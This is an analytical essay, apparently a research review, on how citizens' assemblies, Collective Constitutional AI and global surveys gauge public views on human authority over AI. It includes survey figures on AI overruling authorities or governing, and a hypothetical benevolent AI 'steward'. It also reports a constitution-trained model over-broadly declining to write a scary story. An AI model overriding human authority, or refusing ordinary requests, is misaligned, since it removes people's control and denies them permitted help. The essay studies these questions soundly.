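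This charge seems too strong for some of the Belgian messages. The members wanted stricter treatment of deepfakes than the AI Act provided, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* acknowledged some distance between their concerns and the Act. But the charge is plausible for the "human in the loop" principle, which was already part of EU rules, so the organisers could approve it without conceding anything. If the speakers favoured AI, they probably didn't create the members' wish for human involvement, since the members expressed it despite the speakers' leaning.

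Bayes' theorem shows how little a unanimous vote can reveal about people's motives. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the members of an assembly value human control for its own sake and that they want it only for protection. The researcher expects the assembly to endorse human control with a probability of 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, since current AI makes mistakes and almost everybody wants protection from them. After the endorsement, the probability that they value control for its own sake is

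0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

The vote has moved the researcher's estimate by one percentage point. Now suppose the members consider the reliable AI steward instead, and the probability that a majority would refuse it is 70% in the first case and 20% in the second. A refusal would raise the researcher's estimate from 50% to 78%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a narrow vote on a question that separates the motives could be much more informative than a unanimous vote on a question that doesn't.

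### Which questions assemblies should decide

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that an assembly might be given. Citizens are well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it should accept. Diagnosing a technical incident suits them poorly, because it requires specialists and quick access to information that may be dangerous to share. They also cannot respond to an emergency while it is happening, but they can set limits in advance on what officials may do, and afterwards they can review whether the officials acted legitimately.

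By this standard, the Belgian panel was given a suitable but restricted task. How much risk to accept is a question of values, and one possible answer is that a technology is too dangerous to develop. Petit and Oleart object that the panel's members couldn't give this answer. The Swiss assembly had more freedom to choose its subjects. It proposed that commissions, audits and further citizens' assemblies would help check whether politicians had carried out the national AI strategy. This would give citizens a continuing role, much like the review that Xiyue recommends.

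Values and technical questions are harder to separate in practice. Whether deepfakes belong in the high-risk category depends partly on how much harm people will tolerate, but also on what the category requires and whether those requirements would stop anyone from making deepfakes. The Belgian members had this difficulty with AI's effects on the economy and on power. They admitted that they hadn't reached a fully developed vision of these effects and asked for a separate panel on the topic. One member thought it was politicians' job to inform citizens better about such matters.

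One way to reduce the problem is to let experts draft and citizens choose. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would pick three sets of principles for AI models from drafts by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who collect enough signatures, and companies would have to follow one of the three to win federal contracts. The council would have power over companies, which neither the Swiss nor the Belgian members had. But it could choose only from the drafts it received, so if none limited how far AI could act by itself, the council couldn't choose that limit.

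Others, including Petit and Oleart, doubt that assemblies should have such power. They draw on the political theorist Cristina Lafont, who argues that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". Everyone outside the assembly would have to defer to people they hadn't elected and couldn't remove. Petit and Oleart don't reject public deliberation, but want it connected to parties, unions and open political conflict. If they are right, an assembly's decision to limit AI would not in itself be political control by the public, even if most of the public agreed with it.

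People also disagree about how large the community making these decisions should be. A supporter of a global assembly could agree that assemblies should decide questions of values but object that a national assembly represents too few of the people affected. If Belgians decide how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable, people in Nigeria may bear the risk without having had a say. The Belgian members wanted global agreements, but they also wanted the EU to lead the debate "starting from its framework of values and standards". People outside Europe could reasonably ask why Europe's framework should come first.

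A global assembly of 1,000 members distributed by population would have one or two members from Belgium and about 40 from the United States. This would be a fairer sample of the people AI affects, but the countries that are home to the leading AI companies would have few seats and could ignore the assembly. Lafont's objection would also be stronger, since there is no world parliament to adopt the recommendations or world electorate to reject them.

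The supporter could answer that a global assembly can be useful without making law. It could propose limits for governments to negotiate, and a few willing countries could start, as they did with the landmine ban. A global sample also seems more appropriate for questions of self-authorship, because 40 Swiss residents or 60 Belgians can't decide for humanity whether to accept an AI steward. But even a global assembly would represent only people alive today, and accepting a permanent steward would bind everyone born later.

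## Letting the public write AI's principles, or letting AI govern

Assemblies mostly advise governments, which then have to get companies to change their AI systems. A collective constitution is more direct, because members of the public write principles and a company trains a model on them. It can also show whether people ask for human authority over AI when the organisers haven't raised the subject.

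### How a thousand Americans wrote principles for a chatbot

Anthropic trained its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, the model produces pairs of answers, and training rewards whichever answer fits a principle better. Anthropic's staff chose the principles used in 2023, partly from sources like the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project got an alternative list from the public.

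They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who already knew something about generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced a lot of spam. Participants then used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure". After casting at least 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on.

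The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as requiring AI to report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

To avoid simply adopting whatever the majority liked, the organisers had software divide the participants into groups that voted alike. It found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, somewhat more than the stated number of participants.) Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

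score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

If 86% of both groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, overall support is again about 86%, but the score is only 0.67. The organisers took statements in order of score, from the highest down, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the first statement would have been included.

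*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is fair, although the method requires much more than a majority. The score protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to group them separately. If 10% of each group objected strongly to a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.81 and pass easily.

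### What the principles require of AI

The participants themselves raised the idea of AI ruling people. It wasn't in any of the organisers' 21 statements, the closest of which was that AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity. Three of the statements that passed were that AI should never control humans, that it should not rule them, and that it should have no ambition to rule or lead them. Given the cut-off and the group sizes, at least four in five of those who voted on each statement must have agreed with it.

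The organisers merged them into one sentence, "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so". They then turned it into a training instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The instruction is weaker than the sentence because it only ranks two answers and doesn't forbid anything.

The final public list had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58. About half of the concepts overlapped. The table compares the principles about human authority and freedom.

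| Subject | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Be least likely to control, rule or lead humans | Prefer humans to be in control; show less desire for power and control |
| Obedience | None | Show "a preference for being obedient and less selfish" |
| AI's role | Act as humanity's helper; be used as a tool | Put the good of humanity before the AI's own interests |
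| Freedom | Respect human autonomy and the right to freedom | Support freedom, independence, and rights such as taking part in government |
| Danger to humanity | Be less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity | Be less risky for the human race, including in the long run |

Anthropic had already asked for more human control than the public did. Its principles are more explicit on the subject and cover more of the AI's motives, for example by discouraging concern with self-preservation. The public's principles are mostly about how AI behaves, though one is that AI should show "the least jealousy towards humans".

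The clearest difference is on obedience. The organisers' starting statements included "The AI should be obedient to the user", but the public list contains nothing like it, presumably because it scored too low. "The AI should act in support of democracy" is missing too. Most participants may still have agreed with both, since a statement with 84% support in each group would have missed the cut-off. But the idea that AI shouldn't rule people was evidently more popular than the idea that it should obey them. An AI can disobey its user without ruling anyone, for example by refusing to help with a burglary, and the public list does include a principle that AI should obey the law.

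Participants also disagreed about how AI should weigh freedom against the common good. Statements that AI should put the common good before individual preferences, and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, both failed because the groups didn't agree on them. A statement supporting respect for autonomy passed, perhaps because its wording didn't mention a trade-off.

The principle on ruling and leading comes close to self-authorship because, read literally, it rules out even an AI that would lead well. But nobody asked the participants to imagine such an AI. Other participants wrote that AI should not wish to eradicate humans, so many of the people voting may have had a hostile machine in mind.

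### From principles to a model

To test the effect of the public's list, Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability, which several participants had written about.

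None of these tests measured whether the public model was less inclined to control or lead people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge having no direct way to check whether a model follows its principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that nobody had yet studied this for individual principles. So the experiment shows that a company can train a working model on principles from the public, but it doesn't show that the model has the restraint participants asked for.

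In at least one case, the model trained on the public's principles applied the principle that AI should not be scary more broadly than its supporters may have wanted. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, that model declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles began one about a woman alone in a house. People who voted for the principle were probably thinking of robots, not ghost stories. "Never lead humans" could be applied too broadly in the same way if it made a chatbot reluctant to plan a user's exercise programme.

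The Collective Intelligence Project has since worked on this gap between a principle and its application. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, describes how about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging whether an AI system is politically biased. More than 70% agreed across political groups on what counts as bias. Criteria like these let people specify what a good answer looks like, so developers can test their models against them. The project says its evaluations have influenced how companies adjust their models and plan releases, but it gives no example of a company changing a model to respect human authority.

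The project also ran what it calls alignment assemblies in 2023 and 2024. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were "committed audiences", meaning they promised to take the public's views into account in their decisions. This gives the public less than political control, because the audiences still make the decisions. The 2023 participants had no more power than that. Anthropic's instructions told them they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI laboratory. However, Huang and colleagues say the method doesn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, so participants could influence how a chatbot answers, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one.

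### Dialogues that end in a policy

A second method from 2023 produces a policy instead of a list. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and Irwin (2023) first ran large online discussions with the help of AI. They then used a ranking method to find the points that people from different sides supported, much as Polis did for the constitution. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, turned these points into clauses, and the researchers assembled a first draft. Experts and members of the public helped revise it before a final vote.

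The researchers tried this three times with Americans, to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, information about vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Overall support for the three policies ranged from 75% to 81%. No policy had less than 70% support in any group by age, gender, religion, race, education or party, which is impressive for subjects such as vaccines. A run took two weeks and cost about $10,000 for more than 1,500 participants, or less than $7 each. The English jurors who considered whether AI should explain its decisions received £500 each.

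These approval figures are more informative in one respect than the near-unanimous votes in the Swiss and Belgian assemblies, because they show that about a fifth to a quarter of people didn't support the result. But they don't measure support for human control, since someone can approve a medical guideline because it is accurate, cautious or easy to understand.

Using GPT-4 is awkward in a process about governing AI, because whoever turns a thousand opinions into ten clauses has some influence on the policy, even if people can revise the clauses afterwards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports a similar concern among some participants at a workshop on AI and democracy, who discussed a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people. They warned that the moderator decides what to ask, what to remember and how to convey the answers. Someone who wants humans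 to make the rules for AI might accept a summary written by AI but want a person to check it.

### Why a vote on statements is less reflective

The people who wrote the public constitution didn't discuss anything with one another. They cast about 38 votes each, with a short page of questions and answers for background, and had no opposing experts to question. A participant who disagreed with a statement could vote against it or write a rival one but couldn't ask its author what they meant. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation between participants could produce "a more reflective public voice". Konya's process was more deliberative, with discussion, experts and revision, but its participants didn't spend several weekends together as the Belgian panel did.

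Members of an assembly have to produce one text and can notice when two of its demands conflict, whereas voters on Polis judge each statement by itself. As a result, the public constitution contains both a demand for answers that "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter" and a demand that the AI refuse to help with unlawful acts.

One of its conflicts directly concerns human control. Under the constitution, AI should respect human autonomy but also not allow a human to come to harm "through inaction", a phrase that recalls Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. If a user asks for a route to climb a dangerous mountain alone, respecting their autonomy means helping them, while preventing harm may mean trying to stop them. The organisers left the model to resolve such conflicts. An assembly could at least have discussed how much risk an adult may take before an AI system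 should object.

The participants also voted only once, so we can't tell whether they would still have supported human authority after hearing a good argument against it. Their support is useful as evidence because it was spontaneous.

### Asking permission and outdoing politicians

The Collective Intelligence Project now asks people around the world about AI several times a year, in a series called Global Dialogues. It recruits participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, they answer questions, write their views and vote on other people's. The sixth round, in August 2025, had 1,032 participants, and the project developed it alongside the Stanford forum on AI agents.

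The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports two results that seem to conflict. About eight in ten participants preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money, medicine and family logistics, even if asking made the systems slower. But 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

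If 80% of participants wanted agents to ask permission and 38% rated AI above their representatives, at least 18% gave both answers, which is almost half of the 38%. The two answers may be consistent. When an agent asks permission, people can compare its judgment with their own, whereas in the other question they compared AI with politicians. Someone may well trust themselves most, AI second and their member of parliament last.

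The later results are very similar. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, an index of the 2025 rounds, gives 37%, and the project reports 36.6% for the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The margin of error on each figure is about 3 points with samples of this size, so there is no sign of a change. The project's summary of the earlier rounds, *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, says that slightly more people agreed each time, but if so, the rise didn't continue.

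The same summary says that "the global public" consistently reported that AI could make better decisions, although only a minority said so. The project's review of 2025 puts the share at 58%, but in the index that is the share of people who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The review seems to have attached the figure to the wrong question.

The wording also varies more than it should for such a widely used result. Different summaries of the project compare AI with "elected representatives", "government representatives" or "local elected representatives", and people might rate a town councillor differently from a minister. "Could" is ambiguous too, since a person may believe that some future AI could govern better without thinking that today's chatbots would.

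The participants also don't represent the world well. In the ninth round, 67% were under 35, and participants were disproportionately urban and active online, so they are probably more comfortable with AI than most people. But conventional polls usually cover few countries, and *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), which introduces a measure of how closely a sample resembles the world's population, finds that even large polls of few countries score poorly. Still, with around 15 people per country, the Global Dialogues provide little information about any particular country.

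### Two readings of the 38%

The first reading is that more than a third of people are willing to let AI govern them, and some other results support it. In the 2025 rounds, 28% thought that AI should set aside existing rules or overrule the authorities when it calculates that this would have better results. This is stronger evidence than the 38%, because the question was about what AI should do rather than how good its decisions are. But some respondents may have been thinking of modest cases, such as a navigation system that sends an ambulance through a closed road.

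Support for letting AI govern also predates ChatGPT. Bischof (2019) reports a survey of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, in which a quarter said they would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. Hardly any of them could have used an AI system capable of this, which suggests they were judging politicians more than AI.

Sharing power is more popular. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. If the weights worked like votes, AI would decide any proposal supported by between a third and two-thirds of politicians, which would include most of those that divide a parliament. Participants may not have realised how much power this would give AI.

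Few voters have supported AI politicians when given the chance. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* lists projects in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan that presented AI as a political representative, and says they drew more media attention than votes. Voters may have seen these candidates as stunts, so the results don't prove that people reject AI government.

The second reading, which the Collective Intelligence Project itself leans towards, is that the 38% measures distrust of politicians. In the sixth round, participants trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, while elected representatives, civil servants and social media platforms came last. The project suspects that people are responding to what they find reliable, and doesn't think they are handing moral authority to machines.

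People's views of AI companies also fit this reading. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots, while 36.9% distrusted the companies behind them. Handing decisions to an AI system would also give power to whoever controls it. People seem unlikely to have considered this when they compared a helpful chatbot with a politician they disliked.

Distrust of government doesn't necessarily make people want it to use more AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 3,594 people, whose trust in government averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of these people, 49.0% wanted their government to use less AI and 19.3% wanted it to use more. They may not have wanted to give a more powerful tool to a government they distrusted, whereas the Global Dialogues question was about AI doing better than politicians.

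Distrust of government doesn't seem to reduce the wish for AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who trusted their government were no more likely to want AI regulated than those who didn't. On average, people slightly preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, although Brazilians leaned the other way.

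To distinguish between the two readings, researchers could split participants at random and ask some whether AI could make better decisions than their representatives, and others whether a group of family doctors or randomly chosen citizens could. If half of those asked about citizens preferred them, the 38% for AI would seem to reflect dissatisfaction with politicians, whereas if hardly anyone did, people would seem to see something special in AI.

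### Better decisions are not consent

Sincerely believing that AI would govern better doesn't amount to consenting to its rule. A patient may think their doctor would make better choices about diet and exercise, and still not want the doctor to run their life. In the earlier arithmetic for the steward, the belief raises the expected benefit (B), but someone may still refuse because of the risk of abuse (L) or the value they put on human control (V).

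In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, 36.6% of participants said that AI could make better decisions than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf. Another 8.4% chose a human who decides for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even if everyone who chose rule by AI also thought AI could make better decisions, about nine in ten of the people who thought so preferred another option.

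Participants here could pick an attractive third option, in which they got expert help and kept the final say. Real communities make too many decisions for everyone to study each one, even with an AI assistant, so somebody has to decide the rest. More participants would probably have chosen AI if the only alternative had been a politician. Agreeing with a statement is also easier than picking it from a list, which may explain some of the gap between 36.6% and 3.7%.

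The most important result is that 70.6% of respondents said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even when they were asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. The English jurors could not give this answer because they could choose only between automated systems.

About two-thirds of participants therefore had a reason other than ordinary mistakes to want humans to make the rules. At least 45% of every demographic group that the project measured agreed that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected", while the AI isn't affected at all.

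This reason could be final or protective. Some people may believe that those who live under a rule have a right to make it, even if the alternative is better. This is close to Lovett and Zuehl's objection to lawmaking by algorithm. Others may think that a decision-maker with nothing at stake has no reason to take care, and they might accept an AI that reliably cared about people. The question mentioned accuracy but not motives, so the answers don't distinguish the two groups. Some participants may also have doubted that AI would be more accurate.

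The other third didn't necessarily consent to AI rule, since a person who rejects "never" may want AI to settle parking rules but not the criminal code. In the same round, 33.0% preferred having an AI quickly apply existing rules over having a longer meeting in person. Humans would still have written those rules, so people could accept this kind of automation and keep political control. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI*, an article on surveys in the UK and Japan, similarly reports that people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to it.

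### Speaking for oneself

An AI agent could also represent one person instead of governing everybody. It would interview its user and argue for their views in a discussion with other people's agents. This might let people take part in many more decisions than they have time for themselves. In the ninth round, 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, but only 9.5% would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place.

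Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants went through three versions of the task. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy without any discussion.

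Most participants preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having an agent better than leaving everything to the single AI system. Agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between that system and direct discussion, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction.

This suggests that people get something from participating besides a fair procedure. They may enjoy it or want the chance to change their minds, and they did revise their views more when they took part directly. But participants may also have doubted that an agent would represent them well. They had also agreed to spend time on the study, so the results don't show how often people would attend if each decision took an evening.

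Citizens would have some reason to doubt their AI agents. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the budget if it was told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude had the most influence and those based on Mistral the least. If citizens relied on such agents, a citizen's political power could depend partly on knowing how to instruct the agent and on which company's model it used.

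### The long-run future

None of the results above comes from a question about the reliable steward. The ninth Global Dialogue came closest, with a question that assumed AI was more accurate. But the question didn't specify that the AI was well-meaning or that people could dismiss it, and it was about rules in general, not about who should direct humanity over centuries. The public constitution rejects AI that would rule or lead humans. This is broad enough to cover the long run, but it takes no account of how good the AI's leadership might be.

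A future round could combine the two by describing the steward and asking whether it should ever decide the rules everyone lives under. If the share who answered "never" stayed near 65.8%, most of those respondents would have a reason for human rule that a better AI couldn't remove. If it fell to 30%, many respondents had probably wanted humans in charge because they didn't trust the machine or its owners. A second version of the question, in which the AI set humanity's course for the next thousand years, would show whether people care more about keeping control of the distant future than about the laws they live under now.

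## Whether reflection or the procedure produced the results

After deliberating, American participants wanted more control over AI glasses, and Norwegian participants became more willing to let public services use AI. The simplest explanation is that people thought about these subjects and changed their minds. But the participants were volunteers, the organisers chose the questions and arguments, software ran many of the discussions, and everyone heard what the rest of their group believed. Any of these could have affected the results even if nobody reflected very hard.

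### Who agrees to take part

Of the people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 chatbot forum, 33.5% said they were interested, and 38.9% of those who received an invitation took part. If the organisers had invited everyone who was interested, the share completing both steps would have been about

0.335 × 0.389 ≈ 13%.

This figure is a fairer measure of willingness than the 9% who took part, because the organisers assigned some interested people to the comparison group. The figure was similar in all four countries, from about 12% in Brazil and Germany to 14% in Spain.

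YouGov used weighting to correct for some of the differences between participants and everyone else. Chang and colleagues describe the method, called raking, in which software adjusts how much each person counts until the sample matches the population on age, gender and education together. For example, if graduates make up 60% of participants but only 40% of the population, each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half.

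Weighting works if the graduates who came think like the graduates who stayed at home. It doesn't help if volunteers at every age and level of education are more curious about AI or more comfortable arguing with strangers than people who stayed at home, because YouGov didn't weight for those traits. So Chang and colleagues' claim that weighting makes the results "generalizable to the general population" is too strong.

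How much this matters depends on the size of the finding. Suppose 80% of participants end up wanting some form of control. If only 70% of the other 87% of the population would have wanted it after the same weekend, support in a fully informed public would be about 71%. The majority would disappear only if support among the others fell to about 45%, which seems unlikely. But a difference of a few points between two proposals could easily come from who turned up.

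### What a comparison group can rule out

Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change in opinion from the participants' change. This removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as the news or answering the same survey twice. The effect of repeating the survey can be considerable. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2023 forum and a larger one in 2022 on the metaverse, and found that opinions in the comparison groups consistently moved closer together even though their members hadn't discussed anything.

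For example, Americans in the 2023 forum rated the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed. Their average rating fell by 0.965 points and the comparison group's fell by 0.368, so more than a third of the participants' drop would probably have happened anyway.

The same analysis provides some of the best evidence that deliberation can strengthen the wish for user control. The table shows the estimated effects on four proposals, with asterisks marking statistically significant effects.

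| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user is informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90* | 0.00 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can access and delete the history | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Let users control how predictable the chatbot is | +0.14 | −0.04 | +0.30 | +0.41 |

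In three of the four countries, deliberation made people more opposed to chatbots using their conversations without telling them, and more favourable to it if users could see and delete the history. Only informing users made a clear difference in just one country, Spain. So participants seem to have come to want some control over their data as well as to know what happens to it.

The discussions had no such effect on ratings of control over predictability. German participants' ratings of that proposal rose by 0.35 points, while the comparison group's rose by 0.39.

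The four countries together had about four times as many significant effects as chance alone would produce, so deliberation almost certainly changed some opinions in 2023. Any particular change is less certain, because the two groups weren't entirely alike.

Goyal and colleagues say that the organisers of the 2023 forum assigned people to the groups at random, which should have made the groups similar. But only 39% of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second survey, which took much less effort. Those who deliberated were therefore probably keener than the comparison group. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing everyone they invited, including those who never came, with the whole comparison group. The organisers couldn't do this because they sent the second survey only to invited people who had attended.

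The German results show why this is a problem. Before the event, German participants and the comparison group differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals. Five of the eight significant German effects were on these proposals, and in all five the gap between the groups narrowed. This would be expected if the initial gaps were partly due to chance, because a group whose ratings are unusually low by chance in one survey will tend to give higher ones in the next. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, was on the proposal that chatbots should get their information mainly from national organisations. More than half of that effect came from a fall in the comparison group's rating.

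For the 2025 glasses poll in the United States, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports the comparison group's makeup and initial opinions but not how those opinions changed. The participants and the comparison group were similar in age, gender, education and where they lived, and their initial opinions differed on only two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses. This similarity makes it less likely that the participants were an unusual sample, but it doesn't show how far opinion would have moved without discussion.

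The 2023 comparison groups give a rough idea of ordinary drift. The largest of the 144 changes in their ratings was 0.58 points. Ratings of autonomous capture fell by 0.76 points among the American participants and 1.27 among the Indian ones, so drift probably can't completely explain either fall. The American rise of 0.645 for user-directed capture is only slightly larger than the 2023 maximum. Most of the 2023 changes were much smaller than 0.58, so deliberation probably accounts for a good part of that rise, but a direct comparison would be better evidence.

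The Norwegian poll on AI in public services had a stronger design. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that the poll compared two groups that deliberated on different topics. People in both groups had been willing to turn up and had talked with strangers online, so the rise in support for AI must have come from something specific to the sessions on AI, whether the briefing, the experts or the participants' own reasoning.

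### Who chose the questions and arguments

Meta ran the chatbot and glasses forums with Stanford, and the four countries it chose for the 2023 forum all have many Meta users. Meta also sells AI glasses, so it has a commercial interest in how people feel about them.

The advisory committee that vetted the briefing materials was a safeguard against one-sided claims, but it also provided many of the experts. If its members didn't notice that the briefing lacked an argument, they were unlikely to supply an expert who would raise it. In the glasses forum, 56.5% of the American participants also used a chatbot that answered questions about the topics. The lab had given it only the briefing materials, so it couldn't add a missing argument.

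A one-sided briefing could change how many people support a proposal. The wording of the questions can't easily explain such a change, because it was the same before and after, but it can make support look higher or lower than it is. The words "always" and "without my involvement" probably made the proposal for autonomous capture sound less attractive. If the proposal had described glasses that save moments the wearer would want to keep, without the wearer having to ask, more people might have supported it both times.

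Participants became more positive about AI in all eleven country samples, and it is reasonable to suspect that Meta's sponsorship contributed to this. But they also turned against glasses that record without the user's instruction. We would expect Meta's influence to make participants more comfortable with its products, so this result makes it less likely that Meta's influence produced the demand for user control.

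However, a company may be happy with a demand for user control. Settings cost a company less than a ban, and they leave wearers responsible for what they record. The lab's introduction to the glasses report says that such deliberations help developers "keep technological advances human centered", so a wish for human control was a welcome result for the organisers. The proposals covered who should decide how people use the glasses, but not whether companies should sell them at all. Petit and Oleart complained that the Belgian panel could discuss how AI should develop but not whether it should, and their complaint applies here too.

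The sponsor therefore seems more likely to have limited what participants could ask for than to have pushed them towards their answers. People who would have liked to keep AI glasses off the market could only oppose autonomous capture and support control by the wearer, so their answers looked like those of people who were happy with the glasses and had a preference about settings.

### Software as moderator

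The chatbot, agent and glasses forums all used Stanford's automated moderation, and Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, describe its rules. Each speaker usually has 45 seconds before the next person in the queue takes over. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software sends everyone a prompt, and it also prompts individuals who have been silent for about three minutes. Participants can vote to move on, but the software ends a topic once the discussion runs 20% over its allotted time.

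The software tracks which arguments in the briefing a group has discussed least, and may prompt a quiet participant to comment on one of them. This helps balance the discussion, but it also means that the software puts particular arguments in front of particular people. It doesn't correct false statements or summarise the discussion, and human supervisors decide what to do when it flags abusive language.

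In the glasses forum, 20% of American participants agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The figure doesn't show which way they thought it was pushing, or whether they meant the prompts, the videos or the list of arguments. Participants might have said the same about human moderators. Over 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part.

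An experiment in Finland suggests that automation makes little difference to the results. According to Gelauff and colleagues, researchers randomly assigned participants to meet with a human moderator in person or by ordinary video call, or without one on the Stanford platform. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. A study in Nepal broadly supports this, although it used only audio. Both studies are still under academic review, and neither was about AI. People might mind software running the meeting more when they are discussing whether software should be in charge than when they are discussing fuel taxes.

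The software skips some prompts at random so that the developers can measure whether they work. Researchers could easily use this to check whether the prompts influence opinions, by comparing people who received a prompt arguing against autonomous capture with people for whom it was skipped. If the first group turned against autonomous capture more, the prompts were affecting opinions as well as participation. This might be a legitimate effect of hearing a good argument, but its size would show how much the results depend on which arguments the organisers put on the list.

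AI could have much more influence than this if it wrote a group's conclusions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Participants write their opinions, and one AI model drafts possible statements of common ground. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system shows participants the predicted winner to criticise. In tests, groups preferred these statements to ones by human mediators and ended up less divided.

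But Tessler and colleagues warn that AI assistants might lead people to predetermined conclusions or silence minority views, and that one-to-one coaching by AI increases the risk of manipulation.

### Group pressure and unequal voices

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when like-minded people deliberate, their opinions become more extreme. People seek approval and avoid disagreement, so a group that starts out mildly suspicious of AI may end up strongly opposed to it, whatever the merits. Lynn Sanders and other political theorists argue that some people, often those with less education or status, speak less persuasively or are ignored. Their opinions may then drift towards those of the more privileged members.

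Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested both claims on 21 deliberative polls. They looked at each small group's opinion on each issue, which gave them 2,601 cases. To measure polarization, they took a group's average before (M₁) and after (M₂) and calculated

P = S × (M₂ − M₁),

where S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of the scale and −1 if it started below. A positive P means that the group moved towards the extreme it was already closer to. They measured domination in a similar way, by checking whether the group moved towards the initial opinion of its male, better-educated or richer members.

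They found no strong or regular pattern of either. On average, groups moved very slightly towards the middle and away from the views of their advantaged members. Fishkin co-wrote the study, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Other research is less reassuring. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, about half of which reported that polarization increased and half that it decreased. Many of these discussions had no briefing or moderator. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, analyses a national experiment that defenders of the method often cite. In it, more than 500 American voters discussed five major issues over a long weekend.

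Some of the changes in opinion on AI fit Sunstein's account and others don't. Luskin and colleagues' formula is for small groups, but we can apply it roughly to whole samples. The Americans who deliberated about glasses initially rated autonomous capture well below the midpoint and then rated it even lower (P = +0.76). They initially rated user-directed capture well above the midpoint and then rated it even higher (P = +0.645). Group polarization would produce both changes. In India, however, most participants supported autonomous capture beforehand and most opposed it afterwards. The Norwegians' average rating of AI in parole decisions also moved from opposition to support. If participants had merely exaggerated their group's initial opinion, they wouldn't have ended up on the other side.

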